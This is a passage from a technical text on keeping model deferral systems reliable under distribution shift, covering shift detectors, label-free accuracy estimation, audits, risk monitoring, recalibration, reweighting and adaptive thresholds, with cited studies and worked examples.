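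Hospitals saw a jump of this kind in 2020. Many American hospitals use a model made by Epic, a medical-records company, that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high enough. Like a deferral, an alert calls for a person. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open in 2021 that, across 24 hospitals, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from about 9% to about 21% around the arrival of Covid-19. Over the same period, the number of patients fell by about 35% as hospitals cancelled routine surgery. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence could have raised the rate to at most 9/0.65 = 14%. The rest of the rise must come from higher scores, but we can't tell from the alert rate how many of those patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020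 because of spurious alerts.

A collapse in coverage is weak evidence about accuracy, as a language-model example shows. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) fine-tuned six open models to sort network traffic into five categories. Each model returned the set of categories that cleared a calibrated confidence threshold. Li then ran each model on traffic from another network dataset without changing the threshold. In all 12 tests, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, which amounts to deferring almost everything. An operator could detect this without any labels.

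Gemma-2 9B had both the highest and the lowest accuracy in the same tests. When it moved from the first dataset to the second, its top choice was right 78% of the time, but every set was empty. In the other direction, its top choice was right 0.6% of the time, and 96% of the sets were empty. The threshold had become extremely strict because the models were nearly certain on familiar traffic. Qwen-3 32B, for example, included a category in the set only if its probability was at least 0.988, and after the move it never gave the right category more than 0.866.

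### Comparing the whole distribution of scores

Coverage measures the scores at a single point, the threshold. The scores can change a great deal above and below it while the share that clears it stays the same. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore track coverage at ten thresholds, whichever one the system uses for deferral. Their detector works on windows of recent inputs:

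1. Choose ten target coverages, evenly spaced from 10% upwards and all below 100%.
2. For each target, find a matching threshold on familiar data, and compute a lower bound on the true coverage at that threshold. The bounds use the same kind of binomial calculation as the Clopper–Pearson limit, with 99% confidence.
3. In each new window, measure the share of inputs that clears each threshold.
4. Wherever that share falls to the bound or below, record the shortfall. Otherwise record zero.
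5. Average the ten numbers, and raise an alarm if the average is significantly above zero.

Suppose a window falls short of its bounds by 5, 10, 15 and 10 points at four thresholds and meets them at the other six. The average shortfall across all ten is 4 points. In one of the researchers' examples, a window of 1,000 images of unfamiliar objects still met the bound at 90% coverage, and the largest shortfall was at about 40%. An operator who monitored only a threshold set for 90% coverage would have missed the shortfall.

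The experiment used 49,000 ImageNet photographs as the familiar data and tested windows of 10 to 1,000 images, with and without a shift. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling shifted windows from unshifted ones. The score test applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to the network's output probabilities. The input test applies it to the network's internal representation of each image. All the results are for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

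| Shift | Loss of accuracy | Window | Coverage bounds | Score test | Input test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight zoom out | 1.8 points | 50 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| | | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Weak adversarial changes | 5.2 points | 50 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| | | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not applicable | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

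Detecting mild shifts took far more images than detecting severe ones. The coverage bounds did best in small windows, but the ordinary score test caught up at 1,000 images. The input test detected new content well. With only ten images, another test on the internal representation scored 0.96 on the unfamiliar objects, against 0.61 for the coverage bounds. But the input tests were nearly useless on the two milder shifts. Each figure comes from 15 random splits of the data, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

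Bar-Shalom and colleagues set the alarm level so that 95% of unshifted windows passed. Averaged over all their shifts, the detector then missed 17% of shifted windows of 50 images and 0.9% of shifted windows of 1,000. At that level, a service that tests one window of 1,000 requests each day would get a false alarm about every 20 days.

The alarm level has to come from a trial on many healthy windows, because the significance test in step 5 is too optimistic for small windows. With 49,000 familiar images, each bound is very close to the true coverage, so a healthy window's coverage will fall below it nearly half the time by chance. The test also counts the ten comparisons for each input as separate observations.

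The method's main advantage is speed, because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds. A check took under a thousandth of a second, compared with 95 seconds for the score test against a million stored examples. Its main weakness for deferral is that it records only shortfalls in coverage. If a new domain inflates the scores at every level, coverage rises at all ten thresholds and the detector raises no alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to changes in either direction, so it is safer against inflated scores, provided the windows are large.

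### Estimating accuracy without labels

None of these tests shows whether a shift is harmful. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), their method, uses labelled familiar data to set a threshold t so that the share of answers scoring below t equals the error rate. On new data, the share of answers scoring below t is the estimated error rate.

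In the earlier table of ten invented examples, three answers were wrong, so t lies between the third- and fourth-lowest scores, 0.62 and 0.70. If 45% of the scores in a new batch fall below t, the estimated accuracy is 55%.

Garg and colleagues compared the method with the model's average confidence and with the rate at which two separately trained networks agree. The table shows each estimate's average error in percentage points of accuracy, after temperature scaling on the familiar data.

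| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds within the same classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

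ATC gave the most accurate estimate in every comparison in the table, but an estimate that is off by 11 or 18 percentage points is little use for enforcing a 10% error limit. The errors were largest when the shift introduced new kinds of object, which is the type of shift an operator would most want to measure.

The way t is chosen causes a further problem for deferral. In the invented service, the small model alone is right on 83% of familiar requests, but the system accepts its answers on only 80%. The score t therefore lies below the deferral threshold, and ATC would count every accepted answer as right. In the new domain, inflated scores put 82.5% of requests above the deferral threshold, so ATC would estimate the small model's accuracy at 82.5% or more, when it is about 72%. An engineer can recompute t on accepted answers alone, so that 7% of them fall below it, but inflated scores would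 make that estimate too high as well.

Garg and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar data and of the new inputs, no method can determine accuracy on the new data unless some assumption about the shift fixes the right answers. Unlabelled inputs show how often each input occurs but not which answer is right for it, so without such an assumption, two situations can produce identical unlabelled data and different accuracy.

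In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients are ill, and a symptom appears in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. A classifier that calls everyone with the symptom ill is right 80% of the time, and 60% of patients have the symptom. Later, the share with the symptom rises to 78%. If this is because illness has become more common, and the symptom is as common as before among the ill and among the healthy, then 80% of patients are now ill and the classifier is right 86% of the time. If the clinic is instead seeing more people with the symptom, and illness is as common as before among those with it (75%) and those without it, the classifier is right 78% of the time. The unlabelled records are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

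### Auditing a sample of answers

A small number of labels is enough to detect the failure quickly. Suppose someone checks 200 randomly chosen accepted answers from the invented service. With a selective risk of 7%, about 14 should be wrong, with a standard deviation of 3.6. In the new domain with inflated scores, about 43 would be wrong, which is eight standard deviations higher. Coverage moved by only two standard deviations over 1,000 requests. The table compares both signals and adds an audit of 200 deferred requests, which measures the fallback.

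| Situation | Change in coverage over 1,000 requests | Errors in 200 accepted answers | Errors in 200 deferred requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the engineer sets the threshold | none | 14 | 30 |
| Mixture shift | −16 standard errors | 26 | 30 |
| New domain, scores too high | +2 | 43 | 30 |
| New domain, scores too low | −28 | 14 | 30 |
| Mixture shift with a weaker fallback | −16 | 26 | 100 |

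Telling the five situations apart takes all three signals. Small drifts still take many audited answers to detect. In the table, each new domain supplies half the traffic. In the domain with inflated scores, 35% of the accepted answers are wrong. If that domain supplied only 10% of the traffic, selective risk would rise from 7% to 10%, and an auditor would need to check about 650 answers to put that rise three standard deviations above normal.

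The audit rate also determines how long a failure lasts. At 1,000 requests a day, checking 2% of the accepted answers gives 16 labels a day, so collecting 200 labels takes more than 12 days. During that time the new domain would add about 120 wrong accepted answers a day, or about 1,500 in total. Checking 5% would cut the wait to 5 days.

In a cascade, the large model answers only the requests that the small model defers, so comparing their answers on those requests can't reveal confident mistakes among the accepted ones. Collecting more deferred requests doesn't help. To find these mistakes, the system can also send a random sample of accepted requests to the large model and compare the answers. The sample has to be random because user complaints and ratings come mostly from certain users. In the hospital assistant, for example, nurses rated answers far more often than resident doctors did.

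In the invented service, sending 2% of accepted requests to the large model costs 16 × 20 = 320 units a day, about 6% of the daily bill of 5,000. Some of the disagreements this finds will be the large model's own mistakes. On accepted requests, the large model would be right about 95% of the time in the familiar domain and 85% in the new one, while the small model is right 93% and 65% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they should disagree on about 12% of the familiar requests and 45% of the new ones. After the shift, about half the accepted answers come from the new domain, so the overall disagreement rate rises from 12% to 29%. A sample of 200 would contain about 23 disagreements before the shift and 57 after it, so the failure would still be obvious.

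The models' errors may not be independent, though. Other judges that graded the same answers as JEV, the cheap commercial judge, repeated at least 80% of its most confident errors. A fallback like that would miss most of the mistakes it was supposed to find, so a person has to check at least part of the sample.

### Raising an alarm without crying wolf

Checking the audit results every day makes a false alarm more likely. If each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 days is 64%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checks with a test that reuses all the data so far. An ordinary confidence limit with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs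 with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restored the 10% guarantee but made the test much less sensitive.

Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a lower limit on the error rate that holds at every moment at once with a chosen probability. The alarm sounds when

L(t) > U + ε

Here L(t) is the lower limit after t labels, U is an upper limit on the error rate before deployment, and ε is the increase the engineer will tolerate. If the limits fail with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however often the engineer checks. The method makes no assumption about how the inputs change, and it can use labels that arrive late or in batches. It requires independent examples and a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong.

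The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a small network images of handwritten digits with several kinds of damage and set the tolerance ε to 10 points. Only moving the digits sideways, which a person would barely notice, was consistently harmful enough to raise the alarm. When they added fog to CIFAR-10 images, only the most severe of three levels raised the alarm.

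The tolerance can also keep the alarm from detecting a real failure. Suppose the engineer of the invented service measured the 7% selective risk on 1,000 accepted answers, which gives an upper limit of about 8.5%. If the engineer tolerates 5 points more, the alarm goes off only when the lower limit on the running system's selective risk exceeds 13.5%. The new domain with inflated scores, at 21%, will eventually set it off. The mixture shift, at 13%, almost certainly won't, although it has nearly doubled the error rate.

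When the inputs drift, the monitored quantity is the running risk, the average error rate since monitoring began. A long healthy period therefore delays the alarm. If the first 1,000 audited answers had an error rate of 7% and later ones have 21%, the running risk passes 12% only after about 530 more answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at regular intervals and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This replaces the lifetime guarantee against false alarms with a limit on how often they occur. If one test starts each day and each has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, false alarms are at least 100 days apart on average.

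Later work tries to use fewer labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses none. It tracks how many live inputs exceed a threshold fixed in advance and raises an alarm when that count rises significantly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that such methods need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check, as Garg's proof would suggest.

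Their own method combines a few human labels with many produced by another model:

estimated risk = error rate by model labels on unchecked answers + (error rate by human labels − error rate by model labels, on the checked answers)

Suppose the large model in the invented service grades 800 accepted answers and marks 24% as wrong. A person checks another 100, of which the large model marked 25 as wrong, and finds 15 errors. The large model overstates the error rate by 10 percentage points on those 100, so the corrected estimate is 14%. The correction removes the bias however inaccurate the large model's grades are, but more accurate grades make the estimate more precise. The full method also multiplies both terms that use the large model's labels by a weight, which it lowers when those labels are less reliable.

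Zhang and colleagues tested the combined method with one human label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each time step. On CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor that uses only the human labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor published in 2025 by Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm.

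In a test on a small language model answering multiple-choice and other benchmark questions, the shift began at step 200, when questions that a larger model had got wrong were introduced. The running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, it came at step 450, a delay of 170. With the weakest grader, a model of 3 billion parameters, it came at step 509, or 528 when the weight stayed fixed. The gain is modest unless the grader is good. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened all of these delays.

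## Recalibrating scores and thresholds

Once an audit has revealed a failure, the engineer can correct the scores or move the threshold. For a single score, these are the same repair. The system accepts an answer when s(x) ≥ θ. If h is any strictly increasing function, then

h(s(x)) ≥ h(θ) exactly when s(x) ≥ θ

An engineer who passes every score through h and moves the threshold to h(θ) therefore accepts exactly the same answers as before.

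Suppose the engineer keeps the threshold at 0.8 and fits the recalibration function h on labelled answers from a new domain, where answers with a raw score of 0.95 are right 80% of the time. Then h(0.95) = 0.8, so the system accepts the same answers it would have accepted with raw scores and a threshold of 0.95. Recalibration has in effect raised the raw-score threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, based on the new labels. If the engineer fits h on the old data, the old data determine the raw-score threshold instead.

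Recalibration also can't repair ranking, because a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still scores higher afterwards. For example, JEV's confidence in its hallucination verdicts ranked them no better than chance. An accurate recalibration would give nearly every verdict a score of about 0.53, the share JEV got right, so a threshold of 0.8 would defer them all. That would stop the confident errors, but the cheap judge would no longer save any money. Changing the order takes extra information, such as the features used by an error predictor trained on other unfamiliar data.

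### Temperatures fitted before the shift

Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it acts on the raw outputs and not on the final score. If gₖ is the top class's lead over class k, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gₖ / T))

where the sum runs over the other classes. With two classes there is only one lead, so changing the temperature T never changes the order. With three classes it can. Suppose a classifier's top class leads its rivals by 1 and 10 on image A, and by 1.8 and 1.8 on image B. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.73 for A and 0.75 for B. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.55, so A now ranks higher. Such swaps seem to matter little in practice, since temperature scaling barely narrowed the selective-classification gap in Rabanser and Papernot's tests.

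A temperature fitted on familiar data usually improves calibration under shift, but not enough. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on ordinary validation data, then tested the networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements. Each image dataset had 80 corrupted versions, made with 16 kinds of damage at five strengths. The table shows how calibration error varied across the corrupted versions.

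| Test data | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no scaling | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet, no scaling | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Criteo, no scaling | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Criteo, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |

Temperature scaling cut the median calibration error by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by about 30% on ImageNet, but increased it slightly on Criteo. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, confidence and accuracy still differed by 18 points or more after scaling. These gains matter for deferral only if the engineer treats the threshold as a probability, as in Chow's rule. If the engineer chose the threshold from labelled familiar data, changing the temperature also changes the chosen threshold, so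 the system makes nearly the same decisions with or without scaling.

A fixed temperature can also push scores the wrong way. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes temperatures fitted on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and applied unchanged to another, MIMIC-CXR. Calibration error fell in some of the four cases, but confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which moves probabilities towards 0 and 1. An unchanged deferral threshold would therefore have accepted more answers, including more wrong ones.

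Language-model researchers often avoid the problem by fitting a new temperature for each new dataset. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) does this for every model and dataset, and defends it as a light form of domain adaptation. Calibration results obtained this way show what is possible with labels from the new domain, but they are not evidence that a temperature fitted on one domain will work on another.

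A drop in accuracy is a poor guide to whether an old recalibration still works. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on 1,176 domain shifts, using 13 language models that judge other models' answers. The accuracy gap between the old and new domains correlated at only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with how badly the recalibration transferred. With answers from a second generator, the correlation fell to 0.09.

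The same drop in accuracy can leave recalibrated scores calibrated or miscalibrated, depending on how the average score changes. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the average recalibrated score stays at 0.8, calibration error must be at least 0.2. If the average also falls to 0.6, the scores may still be perfectly calibrated.

### With unlabelled inputs from the new domain

Without new labels, the engineer can reuse the old ones and give more weight to the examples that resemble the new traffic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked this out for conformal prediction. Each calibration example gets the weight

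w(x) = how common x is in the new traffic / how common x was in the old

In the invented service's mixture shift, easy requests fell from 80% to 40% of the traffic and hard ones rose from 20% to 60%. An easy example therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a hard one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Out of 1,000 old requests, the system accepted 720 easy answers with 36 errors and 80 hard ones with 20 errors. The weighted estimate of selective risk is

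(0.5 × 36 + 3 × 20) / (0.5 × 720 + 3 × 80) = 78/600 = 13%

This is the true figure after the shift, and it needed no new labels. However, the estimate is less precise because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 500 here, so the 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones.

The engineer rarely knows the weights in advance but can estimate them by training a classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). In the example, a hard request would get p = 0.75 and a weight of 3.

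Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they resampled the test data to create a shift, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios gave 91.0%. The test was favourable because each measurement had only five features, and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the ratios, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift. The ratios are much harder to estimate for requests in natural language.

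As a safeguard, the method also treats the new input as one more example with an infinitely bad score, so if that input's weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. A deferral system would then pass the request on. But the safeguard depends on a good estimate of the weight. The other classifier, a random forest, was sometimes certain that an input was new, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. Most requests from a domain absent from the calibration set would cause this problem, because there are no calibration examples to reweight.

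Reweighting also assumes that the right answer to a given input has not changed. In the hypothetical clinic, if illness had become more common and the classifier's true accuracy were 86%, reweighting would still estimate it at 78%. Afrin and Shihab point out that when reweighting fails, the engineer can't tell whether the cause was this assumption or the estimated weights.

*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) allows for errors in the weights. The method sorts inputs into a few groups, counts each group in samples of old and new traffic, and uses Clopper–Pearson limits to compute a range of plausible weights for each group. It returns a set of labels, keeping each label that any plausible combination of weights would keep. In the paper's tests, the labels mark an AI judge's verdict as right or wrong, so a set with both labels amounts to deferral.

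The experiments covered 336 moves between tasks, with eight judges and a target of 90% set coverage. In the table, "plain group weights" means treating the measured group shares as exact.

| Method | Set coverage | Average labels per set | Moves below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old calibration set, unweighted | 0.882 | 1.61 | 128 |
| Plain group weights | 0.951 | 1.84 | 59 |
| Plain group weights, stricter setting | 0.970 | 1.89 | 38 |
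| CS-WCP | 0.962 | 1.87 | 48 |
| Plain group weights, tuned on 60 new labels | 0.984 | 1.92 | 11 |

CS-WCP raised set coverage from 0.882 to 0.962, but with an average of 1.87 labels per set, it deferred about 87% of the time. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so every miss comes from the other 13%. If no set was empty, about 3.8/13 = 29% of the one-label sets were wrong, compared with 11.8/39 = 30% for the unweighted method. The improvement in coverage therefore comes almost entirely from deferring more, and the remaining verdicts are about as unreliable as before. Making the plain group weights stricter did about as well as CS-WCP.

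Shihab and Afrin also prove that no method can do much better without an assumption about the new answers. A method that guarantees 90% set coverage must include "right" in at least 90% of its sets if every verdict in the new domain is right, and "wrong" in at least 90% if every verdict is wrong. Because the method sees no new labels, it must return the same sets in both cases, so they must contain at least 1.8 labels on average.

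### With a few labels from the new domain

Collecting a modest number of new labels helps more than any of the above. Salem and colleagues measured how many are needed when Llama-3.1-8B moves from MMLU-Pro to the easier ARC questions. They compared the standard threshold procedure on ARC labels alone, the same procedure on ARC and MMLU-Pro labels together, and reweighted MMLU-Pro labels. The table shows coverage when selective risk is limited to 10%.

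| Labelled ARC questions | ARC labels alone | ARC and MMLU-Pro labels pooled | MMLU-Pro labels reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% | 37.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% | 37.8% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% | 37.7% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% | 37.7% |

Reweighting raised coverage by 9 points from the 28.8% achieved with the old threshold, and it needed no new labels. A threshold set on new labels began to give higher coverage than reweighting somewhere between 50 and 100 labels. With 25 labels, no threshold can pass, because the procedure needs at least 29 accepted answers.

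The average coverage of 27.7% with 50 labels probably combines samples that gave a usable threshold with samples that gave none. A threshold must accept at least 29 of the 50 questions (58%) to pass, so the average suggests that fewer than half of the samples gave a usable one. An engineer with 50 labels should try to get 100.

Pooling the old and new labels helped only when there were very few new ones. With 500 ARC labels, adding the MMLU-Pro labels cut coverage from 70.4% to 41.7%, probably because errors on the harder benchmark still dominated the count. The curve covers only one model and measures only coverage, though a move to easier questions carries little risk of exceeding the error limit. In a move to harder questions, the old labels would make a pooled threshold too permissive, which is worse than losing coverage.

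An audit of accepted answers contains no scores below the old threshold, so the engineer can use it to justify raising the threshold but not lowering it. If scores in a new domain are too low, the engineer needs labels for deferred requests. When the fallback is a person, the system already collects these labels.

### With known groups

If the system can tell which group a request belongs to, it can use a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds get around the limit in the derivation, because applying a different function to each group's scores can change how answers from different groups rank against each other. In Kamath and colleagues' question-answering tests, for example, recalibrating each group separately would raise a score of about 0.6 to 0.80 on familiar questions and lower it to 0.45 on unfamiliar ones.

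In Salem and colleagues' mixture-shift test, separate thresholds eliminated violations of the risk limit for Qwen and Llama. They also cut average risk from 9.9% to 3.4% for Qwen and from 8.6% to 3.2% for Llama. When another model's score defined difficulty, 2% of trials exceeded the limit. Gemma did worse, exceeding the limit in 11% of trials, or 7% when another model's score defined difficulty.

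Their full method adds a general threshold as a backup for questions that fail their own group's threshold. Salem and colleagues set it using only the calibration questions that no group threshold had accepted. These are harder than average, so a threshold fitted on all questions would be too permissive for them. Salem and colleagues also divided the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, each must pass at 99% confidence, which requires at least 44 accepted answers without an error instead of 29.

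This protection greatly reduced coverage. On ARC questions without any shift, coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma.

A system that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer errors, so Salem and colleagues checked whether setting separate thresholds for the difficulty groups helped beyond reducing coverage. In each trial, they compared their method with the single threshold that gave the same coverage, and counted how often the error rate in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10%. Under the mixture shift, this happened in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 1.4% for Llama with either approach. Only Gemma differed, at 8.6% with one threshold and 5.4% with several. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering fewer questions. The matched threshold is not a practical alternative, though, because the engineer would have to know the right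 coverage in advance, while separate thresholds find it automatically.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of group. In the main experiments, the difficulty levels were ranges of the model's confidence score. Separate thresholds for these ranges can do little that a single stricter threshold can't, because the hardest group is the one with the lowest scores. Separate thresholds should help more when the same score corresponds to different accuracy in different groups, as it did for familiar and unfamiliar questions. They then depend on recognizing the group correctly, and a new group has no threshold until someone labels examples from it.

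### With continuing feedback

If the system learns the right answer soon after each decision, it can keep adjusting by itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a rule for conformal prediction with a single moving number, αₜ. At step t the system builds its set as if it were allowed to miss the truth a fraction αₜ of the time, and then updates:

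αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the miss rate the engineer wants, errₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, three steps might go like this:

| Step | αₜ | Did the set contain the truth? | Change | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | yes | +0.0005 | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | no | −0.0045 | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | yes | +0.0005 | 0.0965 |

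A miss makes the next set more cautious, and it takes nine hits to undo one miss. The number therefore settles only when one step in ten is a miss. It also can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the method returns a set containing every possible answer, which never misses, so the number rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses. Since the upward and downward steps must nearly cancel, Gibbs and Candès can prove that after T steps

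|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof needs no assumption about how the inputs change. With the values above, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 28% after 1,000 steps and up to 11.8% after 10,000. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole history, so a system could miss far too often for a week and make up for it later. For that reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

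Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock prices, predicting how much each price would fluctuate. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. At times the fixed level missed far too often, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the moving level, the miss rate over any two-year window stayed within the range that chance would produce. The moving level also worked well on the other eight stocks.

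An engineer can adapt the rule to a deferral threshold between 0 and 1:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(errₜ − α)

Now errₜ is 1 if the system accepted a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. If θ passes 1, the system defers everything and makes no errors, so θ comes down again. By the same argument, the long-run share of requests that get a wrong accepted answer can't exceed α. Selective risk can be higher because it is the error rate among accepted requests only. If 10% of all requests get a wrong accepted answer and coverage is 50%, selective risk is 20%.

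The rule would respond to the dangerous new domain in the invented service, where the share of requests with wrong accepted answers rose from 5.6% to 17.7%. With a target of 5.6% and a step size of 0.005, the threshold would at first rise by 0.0006 per request, or 0.1 in about 165 requests. But this assumes that someone checks every accepted answer, which would leave little reason to automate the decisions.

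In most deferral systems with a human fallback, the person supplies the right answer for deferred requests, and nobody checks the accepted ones. If the engineer counts unchecked answers as right, errₜ is always 0 and the threshold only falls. To fix this, the system can send a random 5% of accepted answers to a reviewer, and the engineer can count each error found as 20. Each error found would then raise the threshold by 0.1. To prevent such large jumps, the engineer would have to make the step size 20 times smaller, and the same correction would take about 3,300 requests.

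*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns only from the requests it defers to experts. The system sorts a language model's answers into a few confidence levels and estimates each level's accuracy from the experts' reviews. Reviews arrive late because deferred requests wait in a queue, and each deferral lengthens the queue.

Setting each confidence level's estimated accuracy to the accuracy observed in reviewed answers can leave an overestimate uncorrected. Suppose answers at one level are right 60% of the time and the system should defer at any level below 80%. If the first three reviewed answers happen to be right, which has about a one in five chance, the estimate is 100%. The system then accepts every answer at that level and receives no more reviews that could correct the estimate.

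Saketos and colleagues address this by acting on the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. After three right answers out of three, this lower limit is only about 1% when the system expects 50,000 requests, so the algorithm keeps deferring. Reaching a limit of 90% takes about 125 right answers in a row. The algorithm compares the limit with a required accuracy that falls as the queue grows, because deferring a request causes more delay when many are already waiting. They prove that the extra loss from learning grows slowly with the number of requests, and they tested the algorithm with Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions.

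The proof assumes that each level's accuracy stays the same and that the experts are always right. If a trusted level later becomes less accurate, the algorithm will still accept nearly all of its answers and receive few reviews that could reveal the change. Under distribution shift, the system therefore still needs random audits of accepted answers.

### What each remedy needs and costs

| Remedy | What it needs from the new traffic | What it promises | What it costs |
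|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old temperature | Nothing | Often lower calibration error, with no guarantee | Can raise confidence in wrong answers |
| Reweight the old labels | Unlabelled inputs that overlap with the old ones | The target set coverage, if the weights are accurate and right answers haven't changed | A smaller effective sample |
| CS-WCP | Unlabelled inputs sorted into groups | Set coverage that allows for errors in the group shares | Deferred about 87% of cases in tests between tasks |
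| Choose a new threshold | About 100 labels or more for a 10% limit | A limit on selective risk in the new domain, with a chosen confidence | Labelling, repeated after each shift |
| Separate thresholds for groups | Labels for every group, and a way to recognize the groups | A limit within each group, even if the mix changes | 21 to 37 points of coverage in Salem and colleagues' tests |
| Gibbs and Candès's updates | The right answer after every decision, or a random sample of them | The target error rate on average over a long period | Bad spells along the way, and slow reactions if labels are few |
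| Saketos and colleagues' cautious estimates | Expert answers to deferred requests | Low extra cost while learning, if accuracy is stable | Many early deferrals, plus audits to catch a later shift |

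## Adding ensembles and measures of unfamiliarity

Recalibration can't change how a single score ranks answers, so a better ranking requires more information. An engineer can ask other models and treat their disagreement as a sign of doubt, or measure how far a request is from familiar data. Either method produces a new score that still needs its own threshold.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same input. For classifiers, the engineer usually trains one network several times from different random starting weights and averages the output probabilities. The copies learn similar answers for inputs like the training data, but their answers to other inputs depend partly on chance. Suppose three copies classify an unfamiliar photograph. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, another gives "dog" 0.90 and the third gives "fox" 0.92. Each copy on its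 own would clear a threshold of 0.8, but no class can average more than 0.38, so the system defers.

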